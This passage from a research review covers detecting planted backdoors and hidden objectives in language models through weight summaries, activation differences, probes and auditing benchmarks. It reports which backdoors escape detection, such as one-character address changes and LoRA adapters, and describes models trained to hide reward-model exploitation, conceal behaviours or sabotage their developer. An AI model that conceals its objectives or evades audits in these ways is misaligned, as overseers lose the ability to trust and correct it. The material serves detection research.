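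The second table covers the whole MLP in the last layer. The script collects the 115 different tokens in the correct answers to six example tasks. It feeds each token's vector into this MLP, once with the base weights and once with the fine-tuned weights, and lists the five tokens whose scores rise most. For one model with the planted rule, the row for "test" lists "invalid" and four variants, such as "INVALID". So fine-tuning has pushed this model towards "invalid" where it is about to write "test". None of 22 harmless fine-tunes had this entry.

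Which word had risen, and where, revealed the rule; the strength of the entry would not have. Bulut measured how far each row departed from its equivalent in harmless fine-tunes. This row scored 9.9, within the range of 5.8 to 14.2 for the most unusual row in each harmless fine-tune. The page can show a rule's effect but not its trigger, because the script feeds in single tokens and never a whole prompt.

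GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, reviewed each page together with the six example tasks and a brief of a few sentences on what the fine-tuning was meant to change. It estimated the probability that the fine-tuned model did something security-relevant that the brief did not cover, and Bulut counted an estimate above 50% as a flag. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 models with the planted rule and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 ordinary models, a false alarm rate of 2.2%.

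The reviewer's verdicts depended on the rows that showed the rule. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed those rows, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. The verdicts also depended on the brief. The reviewer flagged only one of the 47 when the brief allowed the redirect to ".invalid", but flagged 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to some other ending.

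Bulut also fine-tuned 640 models on answers that contained ".invalid" addresses just as often, but only where the task asked for them. The reviewer flagged five of these models. The word almost never appeared on their pages, probably because the base model already wrote ".invalid" when asked to and had nothing new to learn. This is encouraging because it suggests the page shows changes in what a model does, not just words from its training data. It also means the experiment did not test whether the reviewer could tell such changes from words in the training data.

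Sixteen other models had a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable or adding a standard header to the request. The reviewer flagged none of them, although a word from the rule appeared on 12 of the 16 pages. In three reviews, it described the rule correctly in its first finding but gave that finding a low security score. Reading a rule and judging it are therefore separate steps, and the judgement depended on the brief and on the definition of security in the reviewer's instructions.

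### Which rules the summary revealed

The reviewer did much worse on some other rules. Every model in the table had passed a test of whether it had learned its rule, so incomplete learning does not explain the differences.

| What the model had learned | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to an address ending in ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
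| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One-character change to the address | 0 of 12 |
| Redirect to ".invalid", learned by a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

The word "ping", part of the extra request, appeared on 11 of the 15 pages, but in rows for unrelated tokens. The reviewer described the rule correctly only once. A one-character change probably leaves even less trace, because the altered text differs from one address to the next.

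Bulut asked another language model to propose further rules, so that the page's designer was not the only one choosing the tests. Few of the resulting models learned their rules reliably. One harmful rule replaced an error check with a check that almost never fails, and the reviewer flagged none of the 8 models that had learned it. Another added an address to the end of the request, and the reviewer flagged 2 of 8. Bulut interprets this to mean that the method finds rules that replace a whole token at a position the page examines.

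The reviewer also flagged more models when more of the training examples followed the ".invalid" rule. It flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the examples did, and 11 of 16 when 4% did. Six of the seven models it missed did have "invalid" on their pages, mostly in only one or two rows.

A LoRA adapter is a small set of added matrices that developers train in place of the full weights. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last layer's MLP was unchanged and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for 7 of the 48 adapters, and the reviewer flagged none of those. This failure is partly due to which parts of the network the page covers, so it does not show that the adapters' weights contained no readable trace.

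### Simpler ways to find the same rule

The reviewer's success came mostly from the information on the page, and a language model may not have been necessary to read it. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 models, though with 26 false alarms among the 320 ordinary ones. Bulut compared the script with the reviewer on a wider set of reviews, including some in which the brief allowed a redirect. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to models that should be flagged and models that should not, was 88.8% for the script and 92.8% for the reviewer, and the difference was not statistically significant. A trained classifier matched the reviewer's 40 detections when Bulut set its threshold to give no more false alarms than the reviewer did.

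These results also depend on a good initial guess about the hidden rule. The script searched specifically for changes to addresses, and the reviewer's instructions mentioned where the code sends its requests.

The same reviewer found more using a behavioural test that takes little compute. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on the six example tasks, with the correct answers supplied, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. From this list, the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The improvement was large for adapters but not statistically significant for fully fine-tuned models. Like the comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, this test requires running the model.

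None of the six tasks contained the trigger, but the planted rule still made "invalid" more likely where the correct answer was "test". Although the models almost never wrote "invalid" there, the rule's effect had spread beyond its intended condition. That spread may also be why the weight summary worked, since its script examines what a component does with the token "test" without a prompt.

In a small repeat with Gemma 3 1B, the language-model reviewer flagged all 9 models with the planted rule and none of 27 others. A fixed threshold on the page's largest score did slightly better across all the reviews in that experiment, so the reviewer again had no clear advantage.

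Planted rules are much easier to detect when two models can be compared directly. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the weights themselves and let it write its own analysis code. Given 17 pairs of models, each with one harmless model and one with a planted rule, the language model identified the one with the rule every time. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 models with planted rules. It often found the changed output in these models, but did not call it a planted rule unless it could also find the trigger.

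### Signatures without a description

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) detected planted behaviours in adapters they had trained for three language models with two to three billion parameters. Like Bulut's, these adapters changed only attention matrices, but in a single layer. The researchers calculated five statistics for each of the four matrices, including the size of the change, how much of it lay in its strongest direction and how evenly the rest was spread. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on 500 labelled adapters, 400 harmless and 100 with a planted behaviour. Each classifier then correctly classified all 100 of the new adapters it was tested on.

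This is consistent with Bulut's result of 0 out of 48, because the classifier achieved detection, while Bulut's reviewer was trying to name the rule. The 20 statistics describe the shape of a weight change and contain no words. If most of a change lies in one direction, the adapter has probably learned something narrow, but the statistics don't show what. Bulut's page lists words but omits the size of the change. The classifier had also trained on labelled examples of the same kind of planted behaviour, while Bulut's reviewer had seen none.

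Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried both methods on their Llama adapters. They took the strongest direction in one matrix, listed the 20 tokens it favoured most, and looked for the word that the planted behaviour produced. The word's average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples contained the behaviour and 20.35 when 1% did, where 21 means the word was not on the list. The classifier made no errors on a test set that included both groups, so it could detect that something unusual had happened to the 1% adapters even though the behaviour could rarely be read from the list.

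Such a classifier may also respond to any narrow rule, harmful or not. The harmless adapters in this study had learned ordinary tasks, such as answering questions and writing code. Bulut observes that similar earlier work did not include harmless models with a rule as narrow as a planted one, so it is unclear whether the classifier would also flag a narrow harmless rule.

Statistical signatures also transfer poorly from one model to another. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested a statistic that measures how much the size of the weight change varies between parts of the model. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen model with a planted behaviour above a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC was 1.000 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a related model with 7 billion, it was 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, because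 the random seed used in training affected the weights more than the planted behaviour did. For a small Llama model, it was 0.56. Another statistic, the average size of the change, separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but with only six adapters and several statistics to choose from, that could easily be luck.

Larger studies have also found that model size matters. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when clean models are available for comparison. They found that the signatures became statistically insignificant in large, complex models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports an average AUC of 0.77 in one round of that programme's tests on language models. On the hardest task,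 its classifiers did better on the less complex models. This may be because a network with little spare capacity has to change more of what it already does to learn something new.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters, such as whether a network had dead neurons. All the abnormalities in the training data were harmless. The language model detected planted behaviours with an AUC of 0.93 for one kind and 0.81 for a mixture of four. A hand-designed statistic scored 0.93 on the kind it suited and 0.45 on another, while the language model scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four. But to catch 94% of the planted behaviours, the language model also flagged 20% of clean networks, which is a serious drawback where planted behaviours are rare.

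Kabra and colleagues first tried to teach the language model to predict a network's outputs from its weights. It learned to multiply a weight matrix by a vector, but when it had to work through a whole MLP in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%, which a classifier can achieve from the MLP's input alone. Once ordinary code handled the steps between multiplications, accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. The language model could perform each multiplication but could not chain several together by itself. This is one reason a compositional objective may be harder to describe from weights than to detect, since a detector can use simple statistics without following the computation.

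### Rules tied to distinctive words

Most of the rules that researchers identified from the weights had a distinctive word in their output. A model that writes "invalid" where it used to write "test" has to raise the score of one token in that situation, and researchers can look up that token in the vocabulary. If a rule's output varies with the input, the change is spread over many tokens, and each token's score may rise too little to stand out from the changes that all fine-tuning makes. For example, the weakened error check used ordinary code, so no single new word revealed it.

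Dispositions may be even harder to read. Bulut describes an experiment in which other researchers gave a language model two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, one honest and one sycophantic (it told users what they wanted to hear). In four attempts, the language model could not identify the sycophantic version from the weights alone, though it could when it also had attention patterns from running the models. Sycophantic answers can contain almost any words, because they depend on what the user already believes. Four attempts are very few, but we would expect this failure if a rule is readable because of its distinctive words.

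One weakness in the evidence for this property is that Bulut designed the page around the redirect to ".invalid". A page that compared individual characters might reveal a one-character change but not the redirect. The rules also differed in other ways, such as how much of the answer they altered and whether they acted at a position that the page examined. Whether a word is distinctive also depends on the base model, since a word that is rare in one model's answers may be common in another's. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would plant the same rule many times, vary only how unusual its output word is, and measure whether detection changes with it.

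## Probing agents for the goals they pursue

Some agents receive a new goal in each episode, while others pursue the same goal in every episode because of how they were trained. A probe can be trained to find the goal only in the first kind. An agent told to go to the red door in one episode and the blue door in the next must represent the current instruction somewhere in its activations, so a probe can learn to tell the two instructions apart. If an agent always seeks coins, every recording would have the same label, and the probe would have nothing to distinguish.

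A probe can still detect things related to a fixed goal, such as whether a coin is in view. But an agent that avoids coins also has to see them, so probing for coins might work on both agents. To find what makes one agent seek coins, a researcher needs to compare it with an agent that has a different goal. This comparison is difficult because separately trained networks arrange their neurons differently.

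### Reading a destination from a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a changing goal a probe can recover. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. Its prompt contained a square grid in text form, with symbols for the agent, the goal and the walls, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes. The agent reasoned in writing before each move.

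The researchers recorded activations just before and just after this reasoning, at tokens that only mark the boundaries between parts of the conversation. A probe then predicted what a square contained from these activations and the square's coordinates. The predictions for all the squares formed a map.

A probe with one hidden layer labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. It recognised 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on the largest grids. The probe recovered walls less reliably.

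A linear probe reached only 39.1% on the 11 × 11 grids, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. A simpler explanation is the probe's design. Its score for "goal" has the form w·h + ax + by + c, where h is the activations and x and y are the square's coordinates. The term w·h is the same for every square in a grid, so the activations can't help the probe pick a square. The probe would fail even if two directions in h held the goal's coordinates exactly. Probes that estimate the number of steps to the goal don't have this problem, and the linear and nonlinear versions did about equally well. Before the reasoning, the linear probe's average error was 3.40 steps and the nonlinear probe's was 3.16, with R² values of 0.42 and 0.40.

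The agent's plans were harder to recover. The researchers trained a small transformer to decode the next ten moves all at once, so that its later predictions could not depend on its earlier ones. This decoder got the first move right 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% from those recorded before it. The earlier activations gave better results for runs of five or more moves, but the decoder got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because paths often continue in the same direction, and a decoder could learn this pattern without reading a plan.

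The accuracy of the maps fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while accuracy for the first move rose. The agent's destination is therefore easier to read before it reasons, and its next move is easier to read afterwards.

Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the agent acted on the map that the probe decoded. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that the agent often misjudged the grid while still pursuing the goal. But in fairly open grids two of the four moves are often correct, so many mistakes would be correct on an inaccurate map by chance. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size, so the agent had better information than the probe recovered.

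To find out where the agent used this information, the researchers copied in activations from a run with the agent or the goal in a different place. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens the probe had read. Copying every layer at once changed the move, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. A transformer can attend to the grid in its prompt, so altering one copy of the information leaves others intact. A probe may therefore find a goal somewhere other than where the agent reads it.

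A probe for the stated goal can also miss other things that attract the agent. Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door in some grids. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key. They suspect that training taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. This attraction resembles a fixed goal, since it came from training and not from the prompt. The researchers found it through behaviour alone.

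### Subgoals that a network infers

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer to predict the moves of expert agents that visited coloured squares in a particular order. The data contained only what each expert saw and did, not its goals. The colours came in four fixed pairs, and each pair counted as one subgoal, so every route was a sequence of these subgoals.

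The researchers then trained linear probes to identify the expert's current subgoal. The probes were about 30% accurate in early layers, compared with about 25% for guessing, and about 50% accurate around the middle of the network. Perfect accuracy was impossible because the score includes moments when the expert's moves do not yet show where it is heading. As the expert got further along its route, the probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal.

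In networks that had trained for more than 100,000 steps, probe accuracy fell again near the output. The last layers only have to produce the next move, and the same move can serve several subgoals, so these layers may discard the subgoal after using it. Arghal and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, where they recovered better maps from a middle layer than from a late one. An objective can therefore control the output but be hard to read from the layers nearest to it.

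Kobayashi and colleagues also controlled the network through its subgoals. For each subgoal, they trained a matrix U that changed the activations of one layer from h to h + Uh. Switching these adjustments on in the right order led the network along routes that were longer than any in its training data and that combined the subgoals in new ways. The adjustments worked best near the middle of the network, even when a probe could still read the subgoal in later layers.

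These adjustments required labels, so the researchers next tried to find subgoals without labels. They froze the transformer and trained a second network to adjust the transformer's activations to best predict the expert's moves. The second network received the whole sequence, including later steps, and could keep one adjustment for many steps before switching to another. It learned to switch almost exactly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. When the researchers trained both networks together, the second network usually switched only once, at the start.

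Individual adjustments had a weaker effect. In a version of the task with a simulated four-legged robot, the adjustment for "go to blue" raised the robot's success rate at reaching the blue square from 23% to 36%. The method needs no labels, but the experts must pursue more than one subgoal, because otherwise the second network would have nothing to switch between.

Planning can also develop in agents trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Kobayashi and colleagues cite two studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In both, recurrent networks trained this way developed planning routines that unfolded over several steps.

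### A near-perfect score from a random projection

The probes for destinations and subgoals had middling scores. A much higher score can be less informative, as Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* They studied agents that receive a goal as a list of numbers and have to reach it through a maze. A goal can be described by its distance from each of several hundred landmarks, and many researchers have assumed that this helps an agent navigate.

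A researcher might measure how much distance information a goal description contains by training a probe to predict distances from it. In one large maze, Sakib and colleagues found that such a probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether it was given the goal's plain coordinates, a learned description or a fixed random projection, so the scores barely distinguished the three. The probe read the description that the agent received, not the agent's own activations, but a probe on activations could have the same problem.

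The test was saturated because the maze never changed. In a fixed maze, a goal's position determines its distance from everywhere else. The probe can learn the layout from its training labels, so any representation that distinguishes positions is enough, even a random one. Control tasks expose this problem, where the probe learns the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Arghal and colleagues used many different grids, so their probes could not rely on one memorised layout, and R² for distance stayed below 0.5.

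Sakib and colleagues replaced the probe with a fixed formula that has nothing to learn:

estimated distance from s to g = the smallest value of d(aᵢ, s) + φᵢ(g) over all landmarks i

Here d(aᵢ, s) is the true distance between landmark aᵢ and the agent's position s, and φᵢ(g) is the i-th number in the description of goal g. If the φᵢ(g) are true distances, the formula gives the length of the shortest route that passes through a landmark. When every square was a landmark, the formula reproduced the true distances almost exactly. When the researchers described each goal square with random numbers instead, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.004.

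The exact and random descriptions therefore differed as much as possible in what a fixed reader could recover, but the agent performed about equally well with either. It succeeded in 30.0% of attempts with exact distances and 31.9% with random numbers, so it apparently used the description only to identify the goal. Adding a random code for the agent's own position raised its success rate to about 71%, so random codes could help it in other roles. A researcher relying on the saturated probe might have concluded that the agent steered by distance, but there was no sign that it did.

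### Comparing agents with different training

A fixed goal requires a comparison between networks, and Xu and Rivera (2024) attempted one in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They wanted to know how strongly a system pursues any goal at all, not which goal it pursues. Their definition starts from the idea that an agent has to look further ahead when rewards are sparse, meaning that only a few situations earn any. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, as a ratio:

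G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | dense reward)

The ratio is high if training on sparse rewards is much more likely to produce that policy than training on dense rewards is. If both kinds of training are equally common, a classifier that assigns probability p to "sparse" gives the ratio as p/(1 − p).

Xu and Rivera applied this idea to language models by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems. One version learned from every token in each text and another from a single random token, as stand-ins for dense and sparse rewards. Because both versions began as the same model, a classifier could compare their activations directly. Xu and Rivera trained the classifier on these two versions, then tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. It correctly ranked the one-token model as the most likely to be sparse, followed by a ten-token model and then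 the all-token model.

The classifier had therefore learned something about training that carried over to new data, but it may have had little to do with goals, since all the models learned to predict the same kind of text. The one-token model also received much less feedback from each text, so the classifier might have been measuring how much fine-tuning had changed the model. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up quirks of their fine-tuning procedure, and they tested only one type of model.

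Their experiments with simpler agents show how easily this can happen. In a small taxi game, they trained 50 policies on random sparse rewards and 50 on random dense ones. A classifier that saw only the policies' actions could tell the two groups apart. They then altered some policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which should have made them look less goal-directed, but the classifier's ratings stayed about the same. Further changes suggested that it was responding to how often the taxi stayed where it was. A classifier that compares only two groups of agents can use any consistent difference between them, even one other than their goals.

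### Networks that predict the reward

Another option is to study a network that predicts the reward. The goal of reaching the coin is fixed, but whether the agent has reached it varies between frames, so a probe can compare the two cases. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained image networks to predict the reward in CoinRun from the frames before and after a move. The reward was 10 if the agent had just reached the coin and 0 otherwise. Always guessing the average would give a squared error of 0.92. One network's error was 0.046 after 15 passes through the data, and another's was 0.038 after 40.

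Filan then trained linear probes to predict the distance between the agent and the coin. On frames with the coin nearby, the probe on the best layer of the 15-pass network had a squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for guessing the average, so it explained about half of the variance. At the last hidden layer, the error was 1.82, so almost nothing about distance remained in a form the probe could read.

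These results do not show that the networks failed to represent reaching the coin. The reward depends only on contact, so a network can compute it without distinguishing a coin three squares away from one five squares away. The probe also averaged each layer over all positions in the frame. Because the view in CoinRun is centred on the agent, the coin's position in the frame reveals its distance, and averaging discards that position. A probe that read each position separately might have done better in the earlier layers. Averaging does not put the probe at a disadvantage in the last layer, because the network also averages over positions there before it computes the reward.

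Filan also searched for images that would maximise the reward predicted by the 15-pass network, hoping to see what it responded to. The search produced blotches of colour with an average predicted reward of 700, although no real move earns more than 10. The networks also predicted rewards for random noise, averaging 7 to 10 for the 15-pass network and 40 to 71 for the other. When the search began from real frames, the changes spread outwards from the agent and the coin, even after Filan had moved both away from the centre, so the network's predictions evidently depended on the area around them.

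The clearest evidence came from frames that Filan edited by hand. Moving the agent and the coin together to the left lowered the average prediction from 9.7 to 6.0 in one network and 7.6 in the other. Placing the coin above the agent, so that the agent jumped up to it, lowered the prediction to 0.15 and 0.3. The correct answer was still 10 in every case. The networks seem to have learned what reaching the coin usually looks like in the training data rather than the general rule. Filan's tools made it possible to find these errors, but not to explain clearly what the networks were computing.

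### Whether varied training data makes features readable

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had more success with an agent that played CoinRun. They calculated how much each part of a middle layer raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success, then summarised these contributions as a few directions. Several directions responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. When they edited the weights to block the buzzsaw direction, the agent lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed. The agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, so the edited agent must have had another way of detecting them.

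"Understanding RL Vision" reports finding interpretable features only in agents trained on many randomly generated game levels. The paper proposes the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data are varied enough at that level. An agent can memorise a small set of game levels, but when trained on many it needs features that also work on new ones.

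To test this, they varied the number of training levels across seven values and trained two agents at each value. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's eight main features were interpretable. The table gives averages over both agents and, for the features, both judges.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
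| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The agents differed greatly in how interpretable their features were, even though every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels. However, the judgements of interpretability were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge considered 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven".

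Differences between layers also fit the hypothesis. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules. The interpretable features were in the layer that detected objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours, and later ones responded to hard-to-interpret mixtures of objects. But when the researchers added randomly generated artwork to the game, searching for images that strongly activated particular neurons still produced only clouds of colour. The agent could probably still play well by using small patterns of pixels, so variety may help only if the network can't do the task without handling it.

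Filan's reward networks are harder to explain with the hypothesis, because they also learned from randomly generated levels. But all their training data came from one trained agent, which probably reached the coin in much the same way each time. If so, the event that earned the reward stayed the same across levels, which would explain why the networks failed when the coin was overhead.

Varied data may matter mainly because it makes networks generalise. Huang and colleagues' two counting networks trained on the same task, but only the one that generalised had readable internals, so varied data cannot be the whole explanation.

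An agent's goal may be hard to read even when its features are readable. In the levels Hilton and colleagues used, the coin always appeared at the end, where there was also a long wall. They point out that if the agent's estimate of success should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. Someone who can identify both objects in the network still can't tell from the agent's ordinary play which one it is pursuing.

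## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Planting a behaviour in a language model gives researchers a known correct answer to check an audit against, which nobody has for the CoinRun agent's goal. Researchers train the behaviour into the model, confirm that the model shows it, and ask an auditor who hasn't been told what it is to identify it. The auditor may be a person or another language model, and may read the model's activations or only talk to it. By planting several behaviours, or the same behaviour in several ways, researchers can compare which ones auditors find.

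### Auditing games

In an early audit of this kind, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. The model pursued the objective through 52 biases, habits that reward models supposedly score highly although users don't like them. Four teams investigated the model. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) adds that not every team succeeded even with tens of hours of work.

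A later test on a replica of this model suggests that the biases are easier to read than the goal behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used several hundred models with known planted behaviours to train a LoRA adapter that makes fine-tuned versions of a model describe what they have learned. When the researchers added the adapter to the replica and asked 100 general questions, the answers mentioned 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. None mentioned reward-model scores as the aim. Each model in the adapter's training data had only one behaviour to report, which may explain why the answers described separate biases but not the goal that connects them.

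Training a model not to disclose a behaviour generally makes the model harder to audit. Audits of models without such training can go very well. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested three models trained to sabotage the AI developer Anthropic but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models.

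### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed in the weights or activations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds planted behaviours mostly in the strongest direction of the weight change.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations h of a middle layer at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the difference over all the samples:

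δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles relevant text, δ would be close to zero and contain little information. To find out what δ contained, the researchers inserted a multiple of it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and noted which words the model favoured. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the kind of training.

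They also amplified the difference by adding a multiple of δ to the activations while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated requests. One model had learned a preference for cats. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with δ amplified, it began its response with "a cozy cat coffee". This model was fine-tuned only on number sequences, so the trace reflected the learned preference rather than words in the training data.

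The auditor, GPT-5, received the favoured words and the amplified answers, and could ask both versions a limited number of questions. The researchers tested it on 33 fine-tuned models and graded its descriptions from 1 to 5. For most kinds of model, a 2 meant GPT-5 had identified the general topic. To earn a higher grade on a model that had learned false facts about baking, GPT-5 had to name particular facts, such as the oven temperature.

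| What the auditor had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions but no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The differences therefore showed very clearly what the fine-tuning was about, but much less clearly exactly what the model had learned.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by favouring baking-related text in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's value. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. The trace is thus a constant bias, like the CoinRun agent's tendency to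 move right, and comparing two models can reveal it where a probe could not.

If this explanation is right, unrelated training data should weaken the trace, because a constant bias towards baking would no longer help the model in training. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added ordinary text. Even 4,000 unrelated texts greatly weakened the trace, and with equal amounts of each, no auditor averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B, so the trace may have been harder to read partly because the models had learned less.

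A different method could still find much of what the mixing had obscured. Kocher and colleagues compared the scores that the model gives to every possible next token before and after fine-tuning. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, they listed the tokens whose scores had risen most, then counted which tokens appeared on these lists most often. The score for "cake", for example, may rise a little everywhere but never enough for the model to write the word. This method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data, and an auditor that used it also earned higher grades. Like the behavioural test that outperformed Bulut's weight summary on adapters, it needs only the model's output scores. An objective that is hard to read from activations can therefore still be detected from changes in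 output scores that are too small to notice in conversation.

Some of the changed tokens came from the format of the training data. One model had learned false facts about baking and code comments. When Kocher and colleagues grouped its changed tokens by which ones tended to rise together, one group concerned baking and another coding, but a third consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents. An auditor who did not know what had been planted would have to work out that the third group was not a behaviour.

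### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Most audits have covered a handful of models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the behaviour from the effect of how researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to vary both. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, in four ways, producing 56 models. The behaviours included flattering every user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

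Half the models learned from transcripts of conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and the other half from documents describing it, such as fictional reports of researchers observing it in tests. The models in each group then received either weaker or stronger training against disclosing the behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did, though not necessarily to the same degree.

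The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It talked to each model and then listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model in each of 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 with chat plus a tool.

Five of the tools used the model's internals. One listed active features from a sparse autoencoder, and another, the logit lens, translated a late layer's activations into words. A third used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in plain English. The other two steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, one meant to make it more honest and the other to make it more likely to talk about its hidden behaviour.

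The remaining seven tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. Six of them supplied the opening words of the model's answer (prefilling), had the model write the user's next message (user sampling), or had it continue plain text outside the chat format (text completion). Each method came in a basic version and a scaffolded version, in which a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and returned all the results. The seventh tool gave the auditor records of conversations staged by Petri, an automated testing system.

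With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were the scaffolded black-box ones: text completion (58.0%), user sampling (53.2%) and prefilling (51.6%). The basic versions of these tools did no better than chat. The improvement came from having many varied prompts, which the auditor seldom produced on its own.

The model's training affected success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the 13 configurations, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against disclosure, and 22.2% for models trained on transcripts and given the stronger training. The internal tools improved on chat alone in only one of the four groups.

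| Source of the behaviour | Training against disclosure | Effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Less than 1 point of change |
| Transcripts | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The gain in the first row averages the results of tools that performed very differently. In that group, steering for honesty scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 11 points above chat alone. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, each beating chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens gave little benefit overall in any group.

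Behaviours learned from documents were easier to find, possibly because the documents state the behaviour in words, so the model learns a description as well as a habit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any training against disclosure, models that had learned from documents described their behaviour in answer to about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for models that had learned from transcripts.

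Another possible reason is dilution. All 40,000 documents for a behaviour concern that behaviour, but half of the 6,000 transcripts are ordinary conversations. The auditors using activation differences failed at this same one-to-one mixture. AuditBench can't separate the two explanations, because the models that learned from descriptions are also the ones with undiluted training data.

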